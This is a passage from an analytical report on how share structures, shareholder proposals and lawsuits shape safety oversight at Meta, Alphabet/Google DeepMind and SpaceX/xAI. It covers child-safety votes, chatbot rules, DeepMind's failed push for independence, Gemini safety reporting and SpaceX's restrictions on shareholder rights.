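| Data-protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on linking executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

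Large majorities of shareholders other than Zuckerberg voted for proposals that would strengthen their own rights, but far fewer supported proposals about harm to users. If Zuckerberg's shares had carried one vote each, the proposal to give every share an equal vote would have won about 70% support even with him voting against it, but the AI and child-safety proposals would still have lost badly.

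These figures are estimates because Meta does not publish voting results by share class. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged shareholders to support the proposal asking it to do so. Meta's board replied that investors already know how many shares Zuckerberg holds and can assess the results for themselves. The arithmetic above suggests this is roughly true, but it is a poor reason not to publish the numbers.

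Zuckerberg's votes can also keep a subject off future ballots. A company may exclude a repeat proposal for about three years if the last one got less than 5% of the votes cast. The threshold rises to 15% if the subject has come up twice in five years, and to 25% if it has come up three or more times. These percentages include Zuckerberg's votes. At Meta's 2026 turnout, a proposal he opposed would have needed about 81% of the other shareholders' votes to reach 25%. Meta could therefore exclude a subject even if a clear majority of other shareholders had supported it every year.

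### The child-safety votes

Support for child-safety proposals used to be much higher. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026), written by the investor group behind the 2026 proposal, reports support from 56% of shares outside management's control in 2021, 57% in 2022, 54% in 2023 and 59% in 2024. Zuckerberg's votes defeated each proposal.

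The first of those majorities came in May 2021, before the public learned how much the company knew. That September the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. They included the company's own research, which found that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. PRI's *Report on child safety impacts and actual harm reduction at Meta* quotes the newspaper's conclusion that Facebook had made "minimal efforts" to address the problems and played them down in public. Haugen also complained to the SEC that the company had misled investors. She could do so because the company was listed, but the information came from her leak and not from the company's filings.

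The 2022 proposal concerned the sexual exploitation of children on Meta's platforms, and holders of nearly 910 million shares backed it, according to the Investor Alliance for Human Rights. In later proposals, shareholders asked Meta to report whether its safety measures were reducing harm. The two largest firms that advise institutions on how to vote, Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, supported the 2023 version. Proxy Impact complains that Meta has still not published the measurements and targets these shareholders wanted.

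The 2026 proposal instead asked the board's pay committee to study whether it could link senior executives' pay to progress on child safety. According to the proposal's text, published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic justice group, such a link would help investors by reducing fines, lawsuits and lost users. Some investors who wanted better information may have withheld support because they considered pay the board's responsibility. The link would also not have affected Zuckerberg, the person in charge, since he takes a salary of $1 and no bonus. But support of 11% is so far below 59% that a general decline in investors' interest in social proposals also seems likely to explain part of the difference.

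Meta could have changed its executives' incentives. Their 2025 bonuses were based on four company priorities, one of which was to "make progress on societal issues". Proxy Impact notes that the board's explanation of the bonuses it paid covered revenue, users, wearable devices and AI, but not that priority. In March 2026 Meta also gave executives stock options that would pay out in full only if the company's value reached $9 trillion by 2031. These options give executives a strong reason to worry about anything that slows growth.

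### The chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out what the company's AI chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages about children erroneous, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

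Microsoft had tested a model without the required approval. Meta followed an approval process, but the people running it accepted rules that the company could not defend once outsiders read them. Securities law did not require Meta to publish the rules, and investors had little chance of discovering them.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with users who identified themselves as minors. According to Proxy Impact's account of that report, Meta had loosened the chatbots' safeguards to increase traffic, and Zuckerberg had overruled staff who objected. Proxy Impact was campaigning against Meta, but if its account is right, founder control contributed directly to an AI safety failure.

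In 2024 a shareholder proposal asked Meta for a report on misinformation produced or spread with generative AI. Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META for Generative* puts support for it among independent shareholders at 53.6%. That proposal and the two AI proposals of 2026 asked for reports or assessments, so none of them would have prevented Meta from releasing a dangerous model, even if it had won a majority.

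### What the states obtained

In March 2026 two juries found against Meta within two days. One in New Mexico ordered it to pay $375 million for misleading users about safety while predators targeted children on its platforms. Another in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing products that harmed young people, and awarded $6 million. Meta's shares fell 8% after the verdicts, a loss of more than $80 billion for a company worth well over $1 trillion. That loss far exceeded the two awards, so investors were probably thinking about the thousands of similar cases still to come. A Delaware court had ruled that because such claims arose from deliberate design choices, Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against them.

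A much larger case went to trial in Oakland, California, that August. State attorneys general accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, hiding what it knew about the risks, and illegally collecting data from children under 13. Meta denied the allegations but agreed to settle in the second week of the trial.

*Meta agrees to pay up to $18B to settle social media addiction* (De Andres and Alacaci, 2026) reports that $12.7 billion was to go to participating states, while the other $5.3 billion depended on similar measures and payments by TikTok and YouTube. *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B in landmark child safety* (News From The States, 2026) gives a slightly lower total and lists the recipients as 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. The deal still needed a judge's approval.

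According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), the payments run over ten years. Even $18 billion would then average $1.8 billion a year, or about 2% of Meta's 2025 operating profit of $83 billion. The company can easily afford that, so the required changes to its products probably matter more:

- Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either.
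- Meta must silence notifications to minors by default at night and during school hours, and offer them a feed that does not select posts to suit them.
- Meta must stop showing the number of "likes" on minors' posts, and stop offering minors filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Proxy Impact says Zuckerberg had rejected an internal proposal to ban harmful beauty filters.
- An independent auditor gets broad access to information and may talk to the attorneys general. An injunction forbids Meta from making further misleading statements about its safety features.

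Shareholders had asked for a report on whether Meta's safety measures worked. The states obtained an auditor who could check, and changes to the products. They were enforcing consumer-protection and children's privacy laws, and a trial was under way in which Meta could have lost far more. They did not need Zuckerberg's consent as a shareholder, although he could have refused to settle and let the court decide.

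The settlement also lowers the default limit for minors from two hours to one, and requires Meta to pay more, if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms. A company that restricts its product alone may lose users to rivals, so it can more easily accept a strict rule if they must follow it too. AI developers often give the same reason for not slowing down unilaterally. A shareholder proposal cannot resolve this concern because it applies to only one company.

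### Lawsuits over privacy and control

Shareholders have had more success against Zuckerberg in court. In 2012 Facebook promised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to protect users' personal data. The FTC fined the company $5 billion in 2019 for breaking that promise, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of users without their consent. Pension funds and other investors brought a derivative suit that accused Meta's directors and executives of ignoring the 2012 agreement. It was an oversight claim like the one against Boeing's board, but this one reached trial.

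The defendants settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial and before Zuckerberg had testified, according to LiFO's Greek summary of agency reports, *Έκλεισε εξωδικαστικά η υπόθεση για τις ευθύνες της Meta στο σκάνδαλο Cambridge*. The amount emerged in November. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's account of the court papers, *زوكربيرغ تحت الضغط.. 190 مليون دولار لتفادي المحاكمة التاريخية*, puts it at $190 million, against the $8 billion the shareholders had originally sought. The directors' insurers paid, and about 30% of the money was to go to the shareholders' lawyers. The board also agreed to change its rules on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblower protection.

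The settlement was one of the largest ever in an oversight case, but it was less than 4% of the FTC's fine, and the money went to Meta, not to its users. Because insurers paid, the prospect of testifying in public probably deterred the defendants more than any financial loss did.

A second dispute concerns control of the company. In October 2026 Meta announced that it would give shareholders one new non-voting share for every share they held. The plan resembles an ordinary two-for-one stock split, but it would let Zuckerberg sell the new shares and keep all his votes. At present, his ten-vote shares become one-vote shares when sold, so selling half his stake would reduce his voting power from 61% to about 42%. Under the plan, he could sell half his stake and keep 61% of the votes while owning less than 7% of the company.

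Meta says it needs a flexible way to pay for AI. It has forecast internally that it might have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg amid Delaware*. Selling non-voting shares would raise money without diluting Zuckerberg's control.

Investors including California's teachers' pension fund and the Danish pension company PFA sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery. They claim that the board gave in to undue pressure from Zuckerberg and breached its duties to other shareholders. Since March 2025, Delaware law has given deals with a controlling shareholder more protection if independent directors approve them, which is probably one reason the suit focuses on the board's independence. Every director except Zuckerberg counts as independent under the stock exchange's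 rules, but he can remove any of them.

The court agreed in early November to consider blocking the plan before it took effect (Rutz, *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*, 2026). The court had just blocked a stock restructuring designed to preserve the founders' control of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company (Rutz, *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*, 2026). Meta then agreed not to issue the shares before or during a trial due to start on 19 April 2027. The delay also holds up a planned $60 billion share sale (CNA, *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*).

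Meta abandoned a similar plan in 2017, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify about it. The prospect of a trial has therefore stopped him once and delayed him once, which is more than any shareholder proposal has achieved. But both suits defended the interests of investors, not those of people outside the company.

### The case for founder control

Meta's board argues that the share structure lets management concentrate on the long term. The law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani developed a more careful version of this argument in 2016. They argued that a founder may see value in a project that investors cannot yet assess, and that investors might stop the project too early unless the founder has secure control. The same argument could apply to safety. A founder with secure control who understood a danger that outsiders could not see could delay a product without fear of losing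 his job.

Some evidence suggests that Zuckerberg will accept lower profits for safety. In November 2017, after revelations about Russian interference on Facebook, he told investors that spending on security would significantly reduce profitability. Costs rose, and the following July the shares lost about a fifth of their value in one day on news of slower growth and higher spending, but his position was never in doubt.

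In September 2026 Zuckerberg gave an example involving AI, saying that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was responding to calls for the industry to slow down, and implied that a collective slowdown was unnecessary. Defenders of founder control would hope for this kind of delay, but the account comes from Zuckerberg himself, when he had a reason to show that companies could restrain themselves.

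Investors sometimes push a company to slow down. The shareholders who proposed equal voting rights in 2026 pointed out that Meta had lost $214 billion of market value in October 2025 because its AI spending alarmed investors. Zuckerberg continued to spend heavily, and his control of the company shielded him from their pressure. If the spending brings dangerous systems closer, short-term pressure from shareholders would have been the safer influence.

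The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in 2017 that permanent founder control becomes harder to justify as the founder's financial stake shrinks, because he bears less of the cost of his mistakes. Meta's new shares would allow Zuckerberg to reduce his stake while keeping control. A smaller stake would reduce his share of both the profit and the loss from a risky release like the one in the earlier worked example, so it would not necessarily make him favour one. But money would matter less to him relative to his other aims, including winning the AI race, and financial penalties from courts and investors would have less influence on him.

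## Alphabet: Google DeepMind's attempt to gain separate governance

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders believed that no single company should control the AI they hoped to build, and they spent about seven years trying to secure the right to say no to Google. Google eventually turned them down. The laboratory, now called Google DeepMind, builds the Gemini models inside Alphabet, Google's listed parent company.

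### The promised ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at almost any intellectual task. Google later bought the company for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. The founders also obtained promises that Google would keep their technology out of military use and that an ethics board would oversee it.

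Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), a magazine article, describes the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies signed before the sale. The agreement gave the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. One of Hodson's sources said that all three DeepMind founders sat on that board. If this account is right, the founders could have refused to hand AGI over to Google, even though Google owned DeepMind.

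The arrangement had obvious gaps. It apparently did not cover the many profitable systems DeepMind might build on the way to AGI, and someone would have had to decide when AGI had arrived. Neither side published the agreement or named the board's members, so outsiders, including Google's shareholders, could not tell whether it was working. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) reports that Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, hosted a meeting of its safety council at SpaceX and left convinced that Google would never let the council limit the company's power. Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015.

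### The plan for a separate company

In 2015 Google reorganised itself under a new parent, Alphabet, which owns Google and several smaller businesses. DeepMind's founders hoped DeepMind would become one of those businesses, with its own board. According to *Supremacy* (2024), by the journalist Parmy Olson, they later proposed a "global interest company" that would serve the public while Google kept funding it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had sought, among other ideas, the kind of legal structure that non-profit groups use. They reasoned that such powerful AI "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity", according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021).

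A subsidiary with its own board could have turned down requests from Google's product teams, but Alphabet would have owned the subsidiary's shares and could have replaced the board if it refused too often. A non-profit usually has no shareholders, so Alphabet could not have dismissed its directors for refusing to release a model, accept a military contract or hand over AGI.

Even with separate governance, Alphabet could have stopped funding DeepMind. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of the laboratory's debts that year. DeepMind also relied on Google's computers. A right to refuse would protect DeepMind much less if Alphabet could end its research by withholding money, so a separate DeepMind would have needed guaranteed funding for many years.

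Google objected to giving DeepMind more independence because it had already spent so much on the laboratory, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called AI the key to the company's future. After years of covering DeepMind's losses, Google had little commercial reason to give up control just as the research was becoming useful.

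Alphabet's stock-market listing probably doesn't explain the refusal. The company's directors would have had to justify the plan to shareholders, some of whom might have sued. But Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held most of the votes and could have protected any director who supported the plan. A private owner that had spent as much on DeepMind might well have refused too.

### An outside council that lasted nine days

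During the talks, Google tried a weaker form of outside review for the whole company. On 26 March 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, who were to meet four times that year to consider subjects such as facial recognition. The council could advise Google but could not stop a product.

Employees immediately objected to Kay Coles James, a council member and the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove her, and another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

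The council had not reviewed anything by then, so its failure is not evidence about whether outside review works. It does show that a voluntary body is fragile, because no contract or law prevented Google from abolishing the council.

### The end of the talks and the merger

Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call in April 2021 that the negotiations were over. The founders had wanted a body that could refuse Google, but an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the laboratory's work instead. Google noted that Suleyman sat on this board, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), but he had left DeepMind for a job at Google by then.

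In April 2023, five months after the launch of ChatGPT alarmed Google, Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Google DeepMind calls the merged lab "a single, focused team" under Hassabis. He had lost the chance to make DeepMind independent, but he now ran most of Google's AI research. An executive with that much influence might be able to delay a dangerous model even without a legal right to do so.

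That kind of influence ends when the person leaves the job. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). The laboratory's new leader, Koray Kavukcuoglu, did not take the title of chief executive. He said that the mission had not changed and that the laboratory had to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

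Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the laboratory was losing some independence. Google said Hassabis was taking on an expanded role in science and long-term strategy. Alphabet's shares fell around 5% on the news (Fortune, 2026), although Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, announced at the same time that he was leaving. If DeepMind had won a legal right to refuse, that right would have passed to whoever succeeded Hassabis.

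### What a shareholder lawsuit changed

Shareholders had more success than DeepMind's founders in changing how Alphabet governs itself. In 2021 two shareholders, including a Michigan pension fund, brought derivative suits against Alphabet's directors and officers. The court later combined the suits, which alleged that poor oversight had exposed the company to antitrust liability over search, advertising and its app store. By the time Alphabet settled in May 2025, Google had lost two major antitrust cases within a year.

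Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on complying with the law. The plan includes a separate board committee for risk and compliance, and a committee of senior vice presidents reporting to Pichai (Insurance Journal, 2025). Google also promised compliance teams throughout the company, according to Radical Compliance's *Google Promises Compliance Overhaul* (2025). Google denied wrongdoing. The shareholders' lawyers planned to ask for up to $80 million in fees in addition to the $500 million, AppleInsider (2025) reported.

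The D&O Diary (2025), a blog about directors' liability, ranks the settlement among the largest ever in a derivative suit. But it costs Alphabet only $50 million a year, less than 0.04% of its 2025 profit of $132 billion. The changes to Alphabet's structure probably matter more than the spending. A federal judge entered the final judgment in October 2025, and her court can enforce the terms (Bloomberg Government, *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms*, 2025), a protection that Google's ethics council did not have.

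The shareholders who sued said the reforms would reach well beyond antitrust, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet to Pour $500 Million Into Sweeping Internal Reforms* (2025). The reforms could therefore help Alphabet follow AI safety laws, where such laws exist.

### Which directors oversee AI

Alphabet's board set up the Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, and it met once that year. In his letter in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the board's chair, John Hennessy, presents the committee as a sign of "our Board's commitment to robust oversight" and does not mention the lawsuit. The committee's three members are also the three members of the audit committee, which used to handle the same risks. The change gives those directors a separate meeting on those risks but adds no new expertise.

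The committee oversees "principal legal, policy, reputational and operational risks". AI is not on that list, but the board told shareholders that the committee deals with AI risks "as needed" and that the full board is ultimately responsible for them. A group of investors led by the pension plan of the United Church of Canada asked the board to write AI, and its effects on human rights, into the audit committee's charter. They also complained that in October 2025 Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' formal duties, where they had been since 2020.

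The board replied that AI affects so many kinds of risk that broad categories work better, and that regular discussion by all the directors makes accountability clear. It also pointed to its members' technical expertise. Hennessy is a computer scientist, and Frances Arnold won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, but both sit on the committee that nominates directors, not the one that oversees risk.

Alphabet's board has a reasonable case for overseeing AI itself, because AI is central to the company's business and a full board can give it more attention than a neglected committee would. But Boeing's directors were responsible for overseeing risk in general, yet didn't regularly discuss aircraft safety. The best evidence of how much attention Alphabet's board gives AI would be its minutes, which are private.

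Alphabet warns in its annual report that its AI work may lead to "harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination", breaches of copyright and privacy, defamation and cybersecurity problems, in a passage that the investors behind the charter proposal quoted. It adds that these could bring legal liability and regulatory action. The passage doesn't mention mass-casualty attacks or loss of control over AI, which Anthropic at least acknowledged in general terms in its prospectus.

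One possible reason is that Alphabet earns nearly three-quarters of its revenue from advertising. A danger that is central to a company selling only AI may look less material to investors in a broader business, even if the models are equally dangerous to everyone else.

### The founders' votes on AI proposals

Page holds 27.4% of Alphabet's votes and Brin 25.3%, so together they can defeat any shareholder proposal. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates other investors' support by subtracting the votes of all shares that carry ten votes each, much as Mr. CorpGov subtracted Zuckerberg's votes at Meta. The 2025 column below covers only proposals that came up again in 2026.

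| Proposal | Support, 2025 | Support, 2026 | 2026 without ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 30.6% | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on use of data for AI | 12.3% | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | – | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | – | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI | – | 1.5% | 4.6% |

Shareholders had also rejected AI proposals in 2024, including one about misinformation and one about the audit committee's charter. In 2025 they rejected all 13 shareholder proposals, on AI and other subjects, according to TechGraph's *Alphabet Shareholders Reject All 13 Proposals, Re-elect Entire Board*.

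As at Meta, investors other than the founders overwhelmingly wanted equal votes, but most opposed the 2026 AI proposals, which would have failed even without the founders' votes. The charter proposal received especially little support, perhaps because Alphabet had just created its new committee. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that the proposal prompted the committee, but Alphabet had already promised the committee in the May 2025 settlement.

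The founders' votes matter more in determining which proposals can return to the ballot. Shareholders have voted on the proposal on data for AI twice in two years, so under the SEC's thresholds it needed 15% support in 2026 to qualify again. It got 12.2%, so Alphabet could exclude it for about three years, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* predicts that it will qualify in 2027. Without the ten-vote shares, the proposal would have cleared the threshold easily.

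### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other AI developers promised governments that they would assess the dangers of their most capable models. They also promised to be open about how they did so and about any role governments and other outsiders played. Developers usually publish such information in a model card, which describes how they built and tested a model.

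Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, although it claimed the model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins". On 2 April the company told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It also argued that the release was only experimental.

The card appeared on 16 April. It was six pages long and did not mention testing by outsiders, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI. On 28 April Google added that "third party external testers" had taken part, but did not name them.

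That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust", as Fortune (2025) reported. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that the testers of Gemini 2.5 had included the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. But Google said it had given the institute the model only after releasing it to the public, so the institute's tests could not have influenced the decision to release it.

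The three-week delay did no known harm, but it is still worrying because Google later disclosed in a technical report that the model's hacking skills had reached an early-warning threshold, though not the level that Google considers dangerous. Being part of a listed company did not obviously cause the delay, since OpenAI, a private company, was also late in publishing a safety report that year. The listing didn't help either, because securities law doesn't require a model card and the pressure on Google to publish one came from journalists and campaigners.

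The California law in force since January 2026 also requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it. The law would probably cover a similar release today, even if the company called it experimental.

### The weapons pledge

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract lapse and published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

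Google removed that pledge on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but does not rule out weapons.

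In 2014, Hassabis helped obtain Google's promise to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. In 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees asked the laboratory to end its military contracts and create a body to prevent new ones, a request close to what the founders had once wanted.

The pledge was only company policy, which Google could change without asking shareholders, staff or anyone else. A separate DeepMind with the 2014 promise written into its constitution could have kept its own technology out of weapons, even if Google had changed its mind. Google may still be right that democracies would be less safe if their best AI companies refused all military work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google an AI contract worth up to $200 million and gave similar contracts to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, all then private, so commercial and political pressure to work with the military was not limited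 to listed companies.

### Google's defence of internal review

Google argues that its own procedures already do what an outside body would do. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Staff test whether models are approaching these levels. If a model reaches one, staff must make a written case that it is safe enough to release, and an internal review body must accept that case.

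Alphabet told shareholders in 2026 that Gemini 3 had gone through the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google model. In 2025 one of its teams ran more than 350 exercises in which testers tried to make its AI systems misbehave. Google also works with outside evaluators such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

Full-time reviewers with access to unreleased models could easily find more problems than a council that met four times a year. Alphabet is also profitable enough to act on their findings even if that means a long delay to Gemini. A smaller developer with heavy debts or cloud bills would find such a delay harder to survive.

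The framework's weakness is that Google's own managers judge whether a model is safe enough while competing to release it. They can also rewrite the framework, as Google rewrote its weapons pledge. DeepMind's founders wanted to give the final decision to people whom Google could not overrule or dismiss.

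## SpaceX and xAI: a listing with reduced shareholder rights

Elon Musk controls SpaceX more firmly than Zuckerberg controls Meta or Page and Brin control Alphabet. Like them, he holds shares with ten votes each, but SpaceX has also made it very hard for other shareholders to sue or to put a proposal to a vote. Most of those limits became possible only in 2025.

### From xAI to SpaceX

Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in Nevada in March 2023 as a public benefit corporation. In August 2025 CNBC reported, citing state records, that xAI had given up that status by May 2024 without announcing it. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for allegedly abandoning its public mission.

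The change probably made little practical difference, because only shareholders could have enforced the duty to weigh the public's interests, and Musk controlled the company. But it shows that a founder with enough votes can easily adopt benefit corporation status and later drop it.

xAI bought Musk's social network, X, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days before trading began, describes both purchases as deals between companies under common control, so Musk was on both sides. SpaceX planned to spend part of the roughly $75 billion it raised in June on more computing power for AI. The listing therefore gave xAI's work a large new source of money.

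### Votes that Musk can keep after selling

Musk has about 82% of SpaceX's votes, nearly all from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. The public can buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Musk owned 42.5% of the company shortly before the listing, according to *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

Class B holders also vote separately to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, so five on a board of nine. Only they can remove Musk as a director, chief executive or chairman, and he holds most of the Class B shares, so nobody can dismiss him without his consent. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot replace the people in charge, even after a disaster.

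Selling shares would hardly weaken this control. According to the prospectus, Musk holds about 5.2 billion of the 5.7 billion Class B shares. Class B shares he sells generally convert to Class A, so he would keep a majority of Class B as long as he held more than the roughly 0.5 billion that others hold. If those holders kept their shares, he could choose most of the board while owning less than 4% of the company. Zuckerberg needs a new class of shares, and now a court's permission, to get a similar arrangement at Meta.

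The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, wrote to SpaceX three days before the listing to complain that buyers would have "little or no voice" even as their economic stake grew. The council wants ten-vote shares to expire between seven and fifteen years after a company lists, but SpaceX set no expiry date (National Law Review).

SpaceX is also a controlled company, and it does not expect every member of the committee that sets pay and nominates directors to be independent. Shareholders therefore lose an independent check on Musk's pay, much of which depends on launching data centres into space and colonising Mars.

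### Limits on lawsuits

Shareholders at Meta and Alphabet who could not win a vote still won changes in court. SpaceX's bylaws block most of that route.

A shareholder, or a group acting together, must own 3% of SpaceX to bring a derivative suit, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offer price. Investors in the IPO received 4.9% of the company in total, including the underwriters' full allotment of extra shares, so the owners of about three-fifths of those shares would have to join to reach 3%. By contrast, the shareholder who persuaded a Delaware court to cancel Musk's 2018 pay package at Tesla owned nine shares, according to Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company*. An appeal court reinstated the package in late 2025.

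A group that did reach 3% would face a harder legal test than Boeing's shareholders did. Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. Shareholders must overcome that presumption and also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. A Texas judge might count a conscious failure to monitor safety as intentional misconduct, but this is uncertain. Evidence would also be harder to get, because Texas restricts the use of records requests to prepare a lawsuit, according to Renta (2026), in *SpaceX Took Official Step To Go Public*, an article for Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation.

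The bylaws also cover suits by investors who say that SpaceX misled them. An investor who loses $5,000 this way would rarely find it worthwhile to sue alone. Class actions solve the problem by combining thousands of small claims, and SpaceX's bylaws forbid them. They also rule out juries, and send each investor through a sequence of forums:

- The investor must sue in the Texas Business Court, a state court for commercial disputes.
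- Federal law reserves some of the most important fraud claims for federal courts. SpaceX maintains that the Business Court can hear them anyway, but concedes that its position is untested.
- If a court makes a final ruling that such a claim cannot go to the Business Court, it goes to private arbitration.
- If a court refuses to send the claim to arbitration too, a federal court in Houston hears it, still without a class.

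SpaceX warned investors that pursuing a small claim could cost more than they would recover. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) describes SpaceX's arbitration scheme as reproducing everything in federal securities litigation except the class action.

SpaceX's ban on shareholder class actions may not survive in full. Supreme Court precedent supports such bans in arbitration but gives much less support to bans in court, which SpaceX also imposes, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX's Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications*. Lawyers told Jarvis (2026), in *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, that someone would certainly challenge the scheme, and that it could leave the company facing an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

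These limits apply only to people suing over their rights as shareholders. The SEC can still bring charges against SpaceX for misleading investors, as it did against Boeing. Someone whose photograph Grok turned into a sexual image can also still sue or join a class action.

### Limits on proposals

A shareholder who wants a vote on a proposal at SpaceX's annual meeting must also own 3% of the voting shares for at least six months before the meeting. The nuns and campaign groups who file proposals at Meta could not come close to owning that much. The shareholder must then ask for support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Since Musk has 82%, nobody can meet that condition without asking him.

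| Shareholder's power | At Meta | At SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| File a proposal | $2,000 of shares held for three years | 3% of shares, about $53 billion |
| Sue directors on the company's behalf | No minimum stake | 3% of shares, about $53 billion |
| Join a class action over false statements | Allowed | Forbidden by the bylaws |
| Outvote the founder if he sells half his stake | Possible under the present share structure | He would still choose most directors |

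Bruce Herbert, who runs an investment firm in Seattle, told Reuters that the structure "closes the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously". A proposal he filed at Tesla won 49% of the vote. SpaceX's shareholders keep some protections. The company must publish audited accounts and report its risks, its audit committee must be independent, and shareholders who are unhappy with Musk can sell their shares.

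### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

SpaceX could not have listed on these terms a few years earlier. To go public on its chosen date, a company normally needs the SEC to speed up approval of its paperwork. For decades, SEC staff refused to do this for companies that required shareholders to arbitrate disputes. Carlyle, a private-equity firm, dropped such a clause in 2012 after the staff objected.

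In September 2025 the SEC reversed its position. It reasoned that federal law generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements unless Congress has clearly said otherwise, and that its job is to make companies disclose such terms, not to judge them (Mondaq, *SpaceX Becomes The First Major IPO Issuer To Implement The SEC's New*). In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), fund overseers criticised the clause and said they knew of no major US company that had gone public with one before.

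The SEC has also become less protective of shareholder proposals. Its rule sets the $2,000 threshold, and it is unsettled whether a state can allow a much higher one. In October 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argued in a speech that companies may be able to exclude advisory proposals if state law gives shareholders no right to make them. The next month, SEC staff announced that they would mostly stop reviewing exclusions. SpaceX told investors it expects someone to challenge the Texas law on proposals eventually.

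In 2025, Texas passed the laws that allow the 3% thresholds. Musk had already moved SpaceX's legal home there from Delaware after a Delaware court cancelled his Tesla pay. In a case about another Texas company, a federal judge has since upheld the threshold for lawsuits.

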